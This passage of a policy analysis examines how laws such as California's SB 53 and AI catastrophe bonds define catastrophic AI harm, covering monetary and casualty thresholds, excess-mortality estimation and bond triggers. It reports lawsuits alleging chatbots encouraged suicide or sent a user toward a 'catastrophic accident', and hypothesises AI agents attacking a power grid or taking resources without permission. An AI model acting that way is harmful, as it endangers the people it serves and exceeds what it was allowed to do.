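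The Update case probably fails California's conduct list anyway, but the same problem affects cases that meet it. If an autonomous AI agent had carried out the JLR attack, the damage would have been far above $1 billion on the broad reading and perhaps far below it on the narrow one. An autonomous attack that stops factories without breaking them is one of the likelier ways for an AI model to cause a very large loss, so the law should not be vague about it. A sentence specifying whether property includes lost income would fix the problem.

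### Whose losses, and who pays them

The Centre's £1.9 billion estimate covers only the UK operations of the organisations affected, so it leaves out JLR's foreign factories, suppliers and dealers. SB 53's definition has no geographic limit, so losses abroad seem to count as much as losses in California. That suits a law about what a model could do, since models are sold worldwide. A state compensation fund would presumably count only losses within the state.

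According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Centre counts an organisation as affected only if the event costs its UK operations at least £1,000, and then adds up the losses of the affected organisations. An AI accounting tool that cost two million small firms £600 each would do £1.2 billion of damage, but under a literal reading of this method, none of it would count. A minimum makes the counting manageable and excludes little of the loss from cyberattacks on large companies, but it could exclude most of the harm from AI products with millions of users.

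A test can also use the gross loss, which is everything the victims lose, or the insured loss, which is only what their insurers owe. The two can differ enormously. Prolific North's *£1.9bn JLR hack "most economically damaging cyber event to hit the UK"* reported a claim by the trade publication The Insurer that JLR had failed to finalise cyber insurance before the attack. If that is true, cyber insurers may have owed little or nothing for JLR's own losses, even though the attack was Britain's costliest cyber event.

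Reinsurers have good reason to use insured loss, because it is what they protect their customers against. But insured loss is a poor measure for a law, because it would make a disaster seem smaller when its victims could not get insurance. That could easily happen with AI if insurers exclude it from ordinary policies.

### Measuring a catastrophe

Property Claim Services (PCS) gives an event a catastrophe number when it forecasts that insured losses will reach $25 million. That forecast is usually easy to make for a hurricane because the threshold is so low.

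PCS's higher threshold for cyber catastrophes, $250 million, would be harder to apply to the Update case. The event would qualify only if insurers covered more than about a fifth of the $1.2 billion. If they covered 15%, they would owe only $180 million. PCS relies on insurers' knowledge of their own claims, which is a strength when most victims have insurance. But many of the 400,000 businesses in the Update case would never file a claim, because a $3,000 loss is often smaller than the deductible.

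The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimates the gross loss from cyber events. It launched in February 2025 and considers events that could cost more than £100 million and affect several organisations, if there is enough data to assess them, according to The Independent's *UK to get new cyber attack severity rating system*. Its staff collect data from news reports, polling and commercial data providers. A committee of outside experts then spends half a day challenging the analysis and agrees on a category from one to five.

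The category depends on both cost and the number of organisations affected. Category 3 requires a loss of £1 billion to £5 billion and a material financial impact on more than 2,700 UK organisations. The attack on JLR met both conditions. The hackers broke into only one organisation, but the shutdown affected more than 5,000 through the supply chain. Counting the organisations affected separates one company's disaster from a wider one, which a monetary threshold alone cannot do.

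The Centre's first public assessment concerned the April 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and Co-op. It classed them as a single Category 2 event and estimated the cost at £270 million to £440 million, according to Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event*. That range is too wide to show whether a £350 million threshold has been passed. *How M&S responds to its cyber-attack could have a serious impact* (Tuncdogan, 2025) cited an estimated £300 million hit to M&S's profits alone, which is more than the low end of the Centre's range, even though that range covers both retailers and other affected parties. A contract that used the Centre's figures would need to specify whether the low, middle or high estimate applies.

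Both assessments took longer than the Centre's target of 30 days, though it had not committed to that target for its first year. Co-op disclosed its attack on 30 April (Insurance Journal, 2025), and the estimate came in June. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) is dated 2 September, and the Centre's report on the carmaker came 50 days later, on 22 October. That is quick for a loss estimate, and the Centre managed it partly by using anecdotal information that JLR had not verified and by assuming how the recovery would go.

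### Losses that grow after the event

Estimates of a catastrophe's cost often rise for months or years as owners find more damage, late claims arrive, and lawsuits end in larger payments than insurers expected. Insurers call this loss development. Because of it, PCS needed about two years to reach its final figure for Hurricane Katrina. A catastrophe can therefore pass a monetary threshold long after the event itself.

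Breaking down the JLR estimate by date shows how this works. The Cyber Monitoring Centre assumed a weekly loss of £108 million during the five-week shutdown, followed by a steady recovery from 8 October to early January. If production restarted from almost nothing, those assumptions imply the running totals below for JLR's lost production. The totals exclude supplier and dealer losses and the cost of computer repairs, and they don't subtract any production JLR made up later.

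| Date | JLR's lost production so far |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | About £540 million |
| 22 October 2025, when the estimate appeared | About £740 million |
| Mid-November 2025 | About £1 billion |
| Early January 2026 | About £1.2 billion |

These are modelled figures, not a record of what JLR lost. On these figures, this item would pass a £1 billion threshold about eleven weeks after the attack if the contract counted losses that had already happened, or on the day the estimate came out if it counted the expected final loss. Using the forecast is faster but depends on guesses about the future. The Centre warned that its total could rise if the attack had significantly affected the systems that run JLR's machinery, or if production took longer to recover.

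Insurers make such forecasts routinely for familiar events. They look at how much early estimates grew in past events and multiply the new estimate by a similar factor:

expected final loss = loss reported so far × development factor

Suppose victims in the Update case have reported $700 million in losses after two weeks. Multiplying by 1.4 to estimate the final loss gives $980 million, just below California's $1 billion threshold, while multiplying by 1.5 gives $1.05 billion, just above it. Insurers can work out the factor for hurricanes from decades of claims, but nobody has a comparable record for AI failures. The choice between 1.4 and 1.5 would therefore be close to arbitrary, and a payment of hundreds of millions of dollars could depend on it.

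A contract can set a final date after which new losses do not count. An early date gives everyone certainty but leaves out losses that emerge slowly, while a later date keeps investors' money locked up as total losses grow. Laws about planning and reporting have less need for a cut-off because they do not divide up a fixed sum of money.

### Inflation

A fixed threshold falls in real terms every year that prices rise. At 3% inflation, $1 billion will buy in ten years what $744 million buys now, and in twenty years what $554 million buys now. SB 53's $1 billion threshold will therefore cover smaller and smaller disasters unless legislators raise it.

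SB 1047's yearly adjustment would have followed California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. Rounding that finely suggests a precision that no loss estimate has. The Centre's range for JLR, for example, was £500 million wide. But adjusting for inflation was sound, and the provision would have been very easy to keep.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which models and developers it covers. The official would have to take inflation into account, but could not change the $1 billion harm figure. Over time, the bill could cover fewer developers while requiring those that remain to plan for disasters that are smaller in real terms. This looks like an oversight, though the sponsors may have intended it.

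### The case for and against money

Monetary thresholds allow different kinds of harm, such as a ransom, a week of lost car production and a ruined database, to be added together. Much of the total can be checked against invoices and accounts once the victims hand them over. Monetary thresholds also suit insurance because deductibles, limits and premiums are all sums of money. An insurer that owes $300 million wants protection that pays out when it owes that much, and a trigger based on its losses does this more reliably than one based on the length of an outage.

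The most obvious weakness of a monetary threshold is the time it takes to estimate the losses. Small and medium-sized businesses hit by cyberattacks need money within days or weeks, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, an article by a member of the Centre's leadership. By the time the Centre published its estimate of the JLR losses, at least one supplier had reportedly taken out a personally backed loan to keep going. The British government offered a £1.5 billion loan guarantee to support JLR's suppliers without needing an agreed loss total.

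A second weakness is that monetary thresholds give more weight to the losses of wealthier people. Suppose an AI agent defrauds a million poor households of their entire savings, $500 each. The loss is $500 million, half of California's threshold. If it instead takes $2 million each from 600 wealthy investors, the loss is $1.2 billion, which exceeds the threshold, even though most of the investors could still cover their basic expenses. Similarly, the measured cost of a blackout or flood is lower where people earn less and homes are cheaper. A lower threshold would cover the first fraud, but also many smaller losses to rich people and large companies.

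Some accounting methods make this worse. The Centre measures a supplier's loss as its lost profit plus the fixed costs it still has to pay. If the supplier lays off workers, it stops paying their wages, and its measured loss can fall. The Centre also leaves out losses to individuals, so its £1.9 billion figure does not include wages lost by workers at JLR's suppliers, though its report described the layoffs and pay cuts there as a serious human cost.

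A monetary measure can leave out almost all harm to health. In 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, disrupted care and contributed to blood shortages. In a trial of its method, the Centre graded the attack as mid-level. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Centre's technical committee, nevertheless called it one of the most impactful recent attacks on the UK because it "affected people beyond its mere financial impact".

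The Chatbot case is more extreme. Sixty extra suicides a year would lead to funeral bills, lost earnings and perhaps some lawsuits, but nothing close to $1 billion in property losses. Economists can put a dollar value on each death, but SB 53 counts deaths separately, so that value would not count toward its monetary threshold.

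## Casualty thresholds

Official death tolls can be wrong by a factor of more than 40. A casualty threshold has to specify whether injuries count, how serious an injury must be, whether indirect deaths count, whether victims must be named, and on what date counting stops. California's SB 53 clearly settles only the first point, by adding deaths and serious injuries together.

### Which injuries and which deaths

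*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not define "serious injury". US air accident investigators use a more precise rule, under which an injury is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours. They count a death as a fatality only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident, so a passenger who dies on day 31 is recorded as seriously injured. SB 53 counts both deaths and serious injuries, so it would include that passenger either way, but the cut-off matters much more for a test that counts only deaths.

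A definition based on hospital stays would leave out much psychiatric harm. SB 53 may be broader, because its definition of catastrophic risk uses the term "serious injury", while other clauses use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that sues AI companies, represents two people, both now recovering, who allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. If such cases count, enough of them could meet the threshold without any deaths.

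Indirect deaths matter most in the Grid case, where an AI agent attacks a power grid and 70 people die. Blackouts kill people indirectly, for example when a ventilator stops or a generator fills a house with carbon monoxide. SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to a death, which probably covers both examples. It is less clear whether the law covers a patient who misses a week of treatment and dies a month later.

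### Hurricane Maria and Chernobyl

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the first official death toll was 64. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* calls this a gross underestimate. Puerto Rico had not adopted the federal procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly. A government-commissioned study put the toll at 2,975, and the governor accepted that figure eleven months after the storm. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* also cites a Harvard survey that estimated 4,645 deaths.

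The larger numbers are estimates of excess mortality, which is the number of deaths beyond those that would have happened without the disaster. The usual calculation has four steps, shown here with invented figures:

1. Choose a place and a period, such as an island of 3 million people over six months.
2. Count all deaths there in that period, whatever the cause. Suppose there were 14,500.
3. Estimate how many people would have died anyway. At 8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the answer is 12,000.
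4. Subtract the expected deaths from the actual ones: 14,500 − 12,000 = 2,500 excess deaths.

The third step causes most of the disagreement. If 5% of the islanders had left right after the storm, only 11,400 deaths would have been expected, and the excess would rise to 3,100 even though the same number of people had died. This problem arose in Puerto Rico, where many people moved away. A review that accounted for their departure concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths may have occurred by early spring 2018.

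Researchers can depend less on any one set of assumptions by combining models. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* combined 16 forecasting models to estimate how many people would have died in each county without a storm. The estimate is still a range, which can be very wide. The Harvard team, which interviewed a sample of households instead of using death records, reported a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498 deaths.

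A contract could use both kinds of count. *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020* (Azofeifa, Valencia et al., 2021) used confirmed and probable deaths as the lower bound and excess mortality as the upper bound. A bond could pay part of its money when the lower bound passes the threshold and the rest when the upper bound does.

A casualty threshold is hard to apply when most of the estimated deaths are projections, as with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. About 30 people died within months, nearly all from acute radiation sickness. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people with the highest exposure. Scientists calculate such figures by multiplying the radiation dose people received by the estimated cancer risk per unit of dose. Nobody can say which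 cancers the accident caused, and a trigger with an end date could miss deaths from diseases that take years to appear.

The table compares these counts with California's threshold and with the threshold of 100 in New York's original bill.

| Disaster and method | Number | More than 50? | 100 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, first official toll | 64 | Yes | No |
| Maria, excess mortality | 2,975 | Yes | Yes |
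| Chernobyl, early deaths | About 30 | No | No |
| Chernobyl, early deaths and survivors of radiation sickness | About 135 | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl, projected deaths | Up to 4,000 | Yes | Yes |

Hurricane Maria would not have met a threshold of 100 deaths until the governor revised the toll, but even the original, very inaccurate count exceeded 50. Chernobyl would have met California's numerical threshold within months, but only because serious injuries count toward it. That is a good reason to include injuries, since it made projections of deaths unnecessary.

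### Finding 60 deaths among 14,000

Excess mortality works only when a disaster's death toll is large relative to the normal variation in deaths. When many people each face a small, independent risk of dying, the number of deaths typically varies by about its square root. In a region of 10 million people with a death rate close to the US average, about 740 people die in any three days, give or take 27, so the 70 deaths in the Grid case would probably stand out. In a region of 40 million, the normal total would be about 2,960, give or take 54, and 70 more deaths could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

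The Chatbot case is much harder. Suppose that the 100 million users take their own lives at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly the US average:

100,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 14,000 suicides a year

chance variation ≈ √14,000 ≈ 118

The 60 extra suicides a year are about half the size of ordinary chance variation, so nobody could see them in the yearly total. Collecting more years of data helps only slowly, because the extra deaths grow in proportion to the number of years while chance variation grows with its square root. The extra deaths would take about 16 years to reach twice the chance variation, a common standard for a statistical finding, even if nothing else changed the suicide rate. Sixty deaths among 100 million people change the rate by only 0.06 per 100,000, and a recession could easily have a larger effect.

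A study of the users most at risk would be more likely to detect the extra deaths. Suppose that 100,000 users a year have long conversations with the chatbot about suicide, that 200 of them would take their own lives anyway, and that all 60 extra deaths occur in this group. The total would be 260 instead of 200, a difference much larger than the chance variation of about 14. People who discuss suicide at length are already at higher risk than the general public, so researchers would have to compare users in similar distress, for example by comparing the chat logs of users who died with those of similar users who lived.

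Random assignment would deal with this problem better. A company introducing a new safeguard in stages could randomly choose which half of its high-risk users received it first. If the safeguard prevented all the chatbot-related deaths, researchers would expect 100 deaths in the protected half and 130 in the other half. Chance variation in the difference would be about 15 deaths, so one year might give a clear result and two years probably would. The researchers would need to link chat accounts to death records, and someone would have to justify making half the users wait. The study would also miss any chatbot-related deaths that the safeguard failed to prevent.

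Even a perfect study would give only the number of deaths, without identifying the victims. That is acceptable for a risk test, since a forecast of 60 deaths doesn't identify victims either. But under a harm test that requires named victims, the toll in the Chatbot case would be zero.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Courts, by contrast, consider harm to one named person at a time. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The motion for coordination, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discussed eight of the cases, including five wrongful death claims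 over people aged 16 to 48.

The family of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI denies that it caused his death and argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also says he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Individual causation is difficult to prove in such cases because many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already at risk.

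So far courts have mostly decided which cases may continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a wrongful death claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle that case and several others in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. In April 2026 another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)), but neither ruling decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

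In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge that about two dozen self-harm suits over ChatGPT could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Fifty lawsuits would not amount to 50 casualties under SB 53, because some of the plaintiffs survived, the courts have yet to test the claims, and the law requires all the deaths and injuries to come from a single incident.

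Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. Because this allegation concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Such a win could change the company's behavior but would not add to a casualty count.

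AI Frontiers suggests court-awarded damages as one possible trigger for an AI catastrophe bond, and warns that this trigger would be accurate but slow. Settlements are a more serious problem than slowness. A trigger that counted only deaths for which a court had held a developer responsible would never count Setzer's, because the lawsuit over his death was settled.

### $20 million per casualty

SB 53 treats 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage as alternative thresholds, which implies a rate of $20 million per casualty. The July 2025 draft set the casualty threshold at 100, which implied $10 million. Legislators doubled the rate when they halved the casualty threshold, though they may not have thought of it in these terms.

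The US government has its own figure, the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what a particular person is worth. The Department of Transportation's guidance sets it at $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million, so California's threshold weights deaths about one and a half times as heavily as the department does.

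SB 53 gives injuries far more weight than the department does. The department values a "serious" injury, the third of its six levels, at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million. Fifty such injuries come to about $72 million, yet SB 53 treats them as equivalent to $1 billion of damage. A legislator could defend this as caution, since it is often a matter of luck whether an attack kills people or injures them. It is harder to defend in a bond, because investors could lose as much over 51 broken legs as over 51 deaths.

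SB 53 also keeps the two tests separate, so a disaster with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither threshold, even though it is equivalent to about $1.45 billion at the department's rate. A disaster with 51 deaths and no property damage qualifies, although it is equivalent to only about $700 million.

A combined test would close the gap:

(casualties ÷ 50) + (loss ÷ $1 billion) > 1

The 40 deaths contribute 0.8 and the $900 million contributes 0.9, for a total of 1.7. This test would also cover smaller mixed disasters, such as one with 30 casualties and $500 million of damage, so legislators would have to raise the two threshold figures to keep the law's scope the same. They would also have to defend an explicit dollar value for a life, which the current wording does not require.

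The gap matters little in a planning law, where forecasts are rough anyway, but it would matter much more in a liability rule or a bond. Mixed disasters may be common, since an attack on a power grid or a hospital network would probably cause both deaths and financial losses.

### Strengths and weaknesses of counting people

The best reason to define catastrophe by casualties is that deaths matter more than money, and a casualty threshold, unlike a monetary one, gives rich and poor people the same weight. The public can also understand a death toll without knowing how accountants treat lost profits.

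Casualties can be counted quickly in a sudden disaster. In the Grid case, hospitals and coroners could probably confirm more than 50 deaths and serious injuries within days, long before anyone agreed on the $4 billion figure. That speed depends on good death certification and a low threshold, as Hurricane Maria showed.

Casualty thresholds do not count near misses. O'Brien (2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot sent a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport before he killed himself. If the allegation is true, many people might have died, but a casualty count would record one death. A harm test based on money would also miss near misses. Only a risk test or a duty to report dangerous behavior would cover them.

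Casualty thresholds work worst when the harm is economic. The Update case involves no deaths, and would involve none even if the faulty update had cost businesses $120 billion instead of $1.2 billion. An AI failure that wiped out pensions or closed banks might shorten many lives through poverty and stress. But those deaths would be spread over years and mixed in with millions of others, so they would be at least as hard to find as the 60 in the Chatbot case.

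## Parametric triggers

A parametric trigger can allow payment within days because it only requires checking a measurement, such as a storm's pressure or the length of an outage, against the contract. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the measurement doesn't match the harm. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, Xuan You describes how Jamaica's bond paid nothing for the damage from Hurricane Beryl in 2024 but later paid in full for Hurricane Melissa.

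Suitable parameters for AI are hard to find. Outsiders can easily measure how long an outage lasts, but a dangerous model may run without interruption. Other parameters, such as the theft of a model, are better indicators of danger, but often only the developer can observe them. If the bond insures the developer, investors have to trust its reports, whether they hurt or benefit it.

### Four kinds of trigger

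Catastrophe bonds use four main triggers. Suppose a cyber insurer sponsors a $100 million bond and a large cloud provider then fails for 30 hours.

- With an indemnity trigger, the bond pays if the insurer's own claims from the outage pass a fixed sum, say $500 million.
- With an industry loss trigger, it pays if all insurers' claims together pass a larger sum, say $5 billion, according to an independent index.
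- With a modelled loss trigger, a specialist firm enters the outage's length and location into a computer model agreed beforehand, along with a fixed list of the insurer's customers. The bond pays if the model's estimate passes $500 million, whatever the real claims turn out to be.
- With a parametric trigger, it pays if the outage lasts more than 24 hours.

An indemnity trigger suits the insurer best, because the bond pays when the insurer owes money. But claims take months or years to settle, and once they total more than $500 million, the insurer is partly spending investors' money, so it has less reason to contest a doubtful claim. The insurer also knows its customers better than investors do and might use the bond to pass its worst risks on to them.

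*Constructs in Industry Loss Cat Bonds* (2024), by the law firm Walkers, says that industry loss triggers reduce this second problem and can pay sooner, but leave the sponsor with basis risk. An insurer whose customers mostly used the failed provider might owe $700 million and get nothing from the bond because the industry's total losses reached only $4 billion.

A modelled loss trigger is nearly as fast as a parametric one and accounts for who the insurer's customers are, but nobody has a loss model for AI with a track record that would justify relying on it. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) consider the lack of historical data the core problem in insuring AI risk. They suggest copying an exercise from the US terrorism insurance program, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and insurers estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a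 plane crash on data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Similar estimates for AI disasters could give modellers a starting point, though they would describe events that nobody has seen.

| Trigger | Speed | Fit with the sponsor's loss | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's own loss | Months or years | Close | The sponsor, through the policies it sells and the claims it accepts |
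| Industry loss | Weeks to years | Moderate | Hard for any one insurer, unless it is very large |
| Modelled loss | Days or weeks | Depends on the model | Whoever chooses the model or supplies the customer list |
| Parameter | Days | Often loose | Anyone who controls the parameter or its measurement |

Parametric triggers usually give sponsors good incentives. The payment stays the same however large the claims are, so the sponsor keeps whatever it saves by limiting them. This depends on the sponsor having no influence over the parameter, as when a government buys cover triggered by a hurricane's pressure. An AI developer may be able to influence the parameter by switching off its own model.

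### What cyber catastrophe bonds use

Cyber catastrophe bonds are the closest thing to an AI catastrophe bond that investors have bought. The insurer Beazley sponsored the first one, a private $45 million deal, in January 2023. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2023), investors would start to lose money if losses on Beazley's cyber policies from a single event exceeded $300 million.

Most later deals were also triggered by the sponsor's own loss. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) listed ten cyber deals from January 2023 to September 2024, eight of them catastrophe bonds. Seven had indemnity triggers, two used an industry loss index from the data firm PERILS, and one was parametric. The parametric deal supplied $13.75 million of the roughly $1.02 billion of cover. By March 2026, the trade publication Artemis had listed 14 cyber catastrophe bonds (*Hannover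 Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m*). Only three were parametric, all from the same series.

Beazley raised $300 million in December 2025 through the largest deal so far in its PoleStar Re series. The deal's three classes of notes cover different layers of Beazley's loss from one event. The prices below come from Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*, and the last column divides the investors' return by the expected loss.

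| Class | Layer of Beazley's loss | Chance of any payout | Expected loss | Investors' return | Return ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Each class of notes covers only a share of its layer. The Class C notes, for example, cover $60 million of a $100 million layer, so Beazley must bear or reinsure the other $40 million. This gives Beazley a continuing reason to control claims.

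These bonds generally define an event as a single occurrence, but Pain found that their definitions differ in the kinds of attack or failure they include, the time limits they set and the damage they count. The bonds' exclusions for war and critical infrastructure also differ. A broad infrastructure exclusion could rule out the Grid case, even though the attack is sudden, enormous and clearly a single event.

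These bonds also start to pay only when losses are very high. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reported an estimate that a recent outage would cost insurers $100 million to $1 billion. Even if the total were $1 billion, it would be divided among many insurers, so each insurer's loss would probably be well below the $500 million at which Class C starts to pay.

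Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026) reported in July that the investment manager Man Group expected existing bonds to withstand the effects of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's advanced cybersecurity model, because the bonds cover single occurrences and start paying only after very large losses. These terms protect investors, but they might leave insurers with no payout in the Hidden flaw case, where unrelated criminals exploit the same AI-written weakness in many separate attacks.

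### The cloud outage bond

The three parametric bonds belong to Cumulus Re, a series that protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against cloud outages. The latest covers $35 million for a year. Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026) explains that the bond pays out after sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in specified US and EU regions. The regions fall into three tiers, each with its own payout formula.

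The first two bonds would pay only if an outage lasted more than 24 hours. Neither bond paid, although each of the three providers had at least one significant outage in an important region in the second half of 2025. That could be what Hannover Re wanted, since it was buying protection against a rare disaster. A business that loses most of its customers in the first six hours would need a different trigger.

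Investors paid $93 for every $100 of the 2026 notes, according to Artemis. They will earn about 7.5% over the year (7 ÷ 93) if no outage qualifies, and can lose what they paid if one does.

Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud services, designed the trigger, modelled the risk and measures the outages. Using one outside firm is much better than relying on the cloud providers' own status pages, but investors depend on that firm's data and judgment. A bond for AI outages could use the same method, with automated requests to each major model every few minutes and a second monitoring firm to check disputed readings.

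### Reti and Weil's AI catastrophe bond

In January 2026, Reti and Weil proposed in AI Frontiers that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. Independent assessors would score the developer's safety practices on a "Catastrophic Risk Index," and a worse score would mean a higher coupon, so the bond would reward safety even if no disaster ever happened.

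Reti and Weil discuss three triggers. A court trigger would pay when a court awarded damages against the developer. A parametric trigger would pay after a measurable event, such as an AI autonomously gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. An index trigger would pay when AI-related losses across the industry passed a set level. This would remove the need to decide which company's model caused the losses, though someone would still have to decide which losses AI caused. An index trigger would also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, since all developers would share the cost of one company's failure.

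They suggest that the most practical early design might combine two of these. A technical failure would move investors' money into escrow, where a neutral party holds it, and victims would receive it after a court confirmed liability. Without the escrow, investors could take their money back before the court ruled, because a bond usually matures within a few years and a lawsuit can last longer.

But victims would wait as long as they would under a pure court trigger. Investors would also want compensation for having their money locked up, including after false alarms. And many cases settle before a ruling, as the Character.AI lawsuits did, so the contract would have to treat some settlements as confirmation. Releasing perhaps a tenth of the money immediately, for emergency costs, would help victims sooner, but investors would have to accept losing it even if the court later cleared the developer.

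The amounts are small. Reti and Weil suppose that five large developers each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. Dividing this by their estimated coupon of 10% to 14% gives the size of the fund:

$50 million ÷ 14% ≈ $357 million

$50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million

The larger figure, $500 million, is half the smallest property loss that could count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, and an eighth of the $4 billion loss in the Grid case. If the developers shared one fund, a disaster caused by one of them could empty it and leave the other four without cover. If they had separate funds, each developer would have only $71 million to $100 million.

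Beazley's Class C cyber notes offer a rough check on the price. Their expected loss is 2.05%, close to the 2% that Reti and Weil assume, and they pay 10.5%, near the bottom of the 10% to 14% range. Investors would probably charge more for AI risk, because insurers have sold cyber cover for about two decades and have no similar record with AI. At a coupon of 20%, the same $50 million would support only $250 million of bonds.

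Reti and Weil consider their estimate a minimum and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At their coupon rates, a market that size would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year. It would also need investors who could tolerate losing money on the bond just as AI shares fell, though some might offset the loss by betting against technology stocks.

They add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they did not understand the trigger, and a failed sale would not show which reason was correct.

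### Letting developers choose the trigger

A similar proposal, for "AI risk bonds," would require each developer to define its own trigger before selling the bond. The argument is that AI models behave in ways nobody can list in advance, so an official list of triggers would soon be out of date. Investors would demand a higher return if a trigger was too vague or too narrow.

The mathematical model behind the proposal supports a different conclusion about narrow triggers. It treats the effect of an AI system as a random number with average μ and spread s. Investors lose their money if the effect is as bad as a threshold τ, or worse. Under the distribution that the model assumes, the chance of this is:

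chance of payout = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ) ÷ s))

If the threshold is 4s below the average, the chance that the bond is triggered is about 1.8%. If the developer sets it at 6s below, the chance falls to about 0.25%. Investors will accept a lower return on the second bond because it is safer for them, so the developer saves money by choosing a trigger that will hardly ever pay victims.

Investors have good reason to dislike a vague trigger, because they cannot tell when they will lose money. They have no similar reason to dislike a trigger that is clear but almost impossible to meet. If a law required developers to hold bonds with parametric triggers, the regulator would also need to set a minimum standard for the trigger.

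### Candidate AI parameters

A useful AI parameter must be visible to outsiders, hard for the insured party to influence, and closely linked to harm. The table applies these tests to four candidates, assuming the developer is the insured party.

| Parameter | Can outsiders observe it? | Can the developer influence it? | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of provider outage | Yes, with independent monitoring | Yes | Good for lost business, poor for most other harm |
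| Withdrawal of a model | Usually, for public models | Yes, it usually makes the decision | Moderate |
| Theft of model weights | Rarely, unless the thief publishes them | Yes, through detection and reporting | Uncertain and possibly delayed |
| Resources an AI takes without permission | Partly, from bank and cloud records | Yes, through its logs and its definition of permission | Potentially strong, but hard to define |

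*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers outages, rollbacks to an earlier model and suspensions as possible triggers, and rates moral hazard as low for the insurers that would buy the cover. That rating makes sense if the buyer insures businesses that use AI and has no control over the provider, but Reti and Weil's bonds would insure the developer, which does have control.

Outage hours are the easiest of the four to use, but they would miss all four test cases. In the Update case, a monitoring firm that checked only whether the faulty model answered would record nine days of normal service. It could also check whether the answers to a fixed set of questions had worsened, but the fault might affect only tasks those questions did not cover.

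A withdrawal trigger would do better in the Update case if the developer pulled the faulty version on the ninth day, but it would also produce false alarms. Anthropic's shutdown of two models under the government's June 2026 order would have set off a simple version of the trigger, although no catastrophe had occurred.

Using withdrawal as a trigger also creates bad incentives. A developer that received money for withdrawing a model might do so too readily, while one that lost money by withdrawing it might leave a dangerous model running. An outside body could confirm that a withdrawal was for safety reasons, but the trigger would then depend on that body's judgment, and payouts would be slower.

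The theft of a model's weights is a warning that harm may follow. The thief may never use them, or may use them years later, and a developer with poor security may not notice the theft. The FRONTIER Act's proposed duty to report unauthorized access would create an official record that a contract could cite. The clearest version of this trigger would require the weights to appear in public, where experts could compare them with the originals. That version would miss a theft by a government or criminal group that kept the weights secret.

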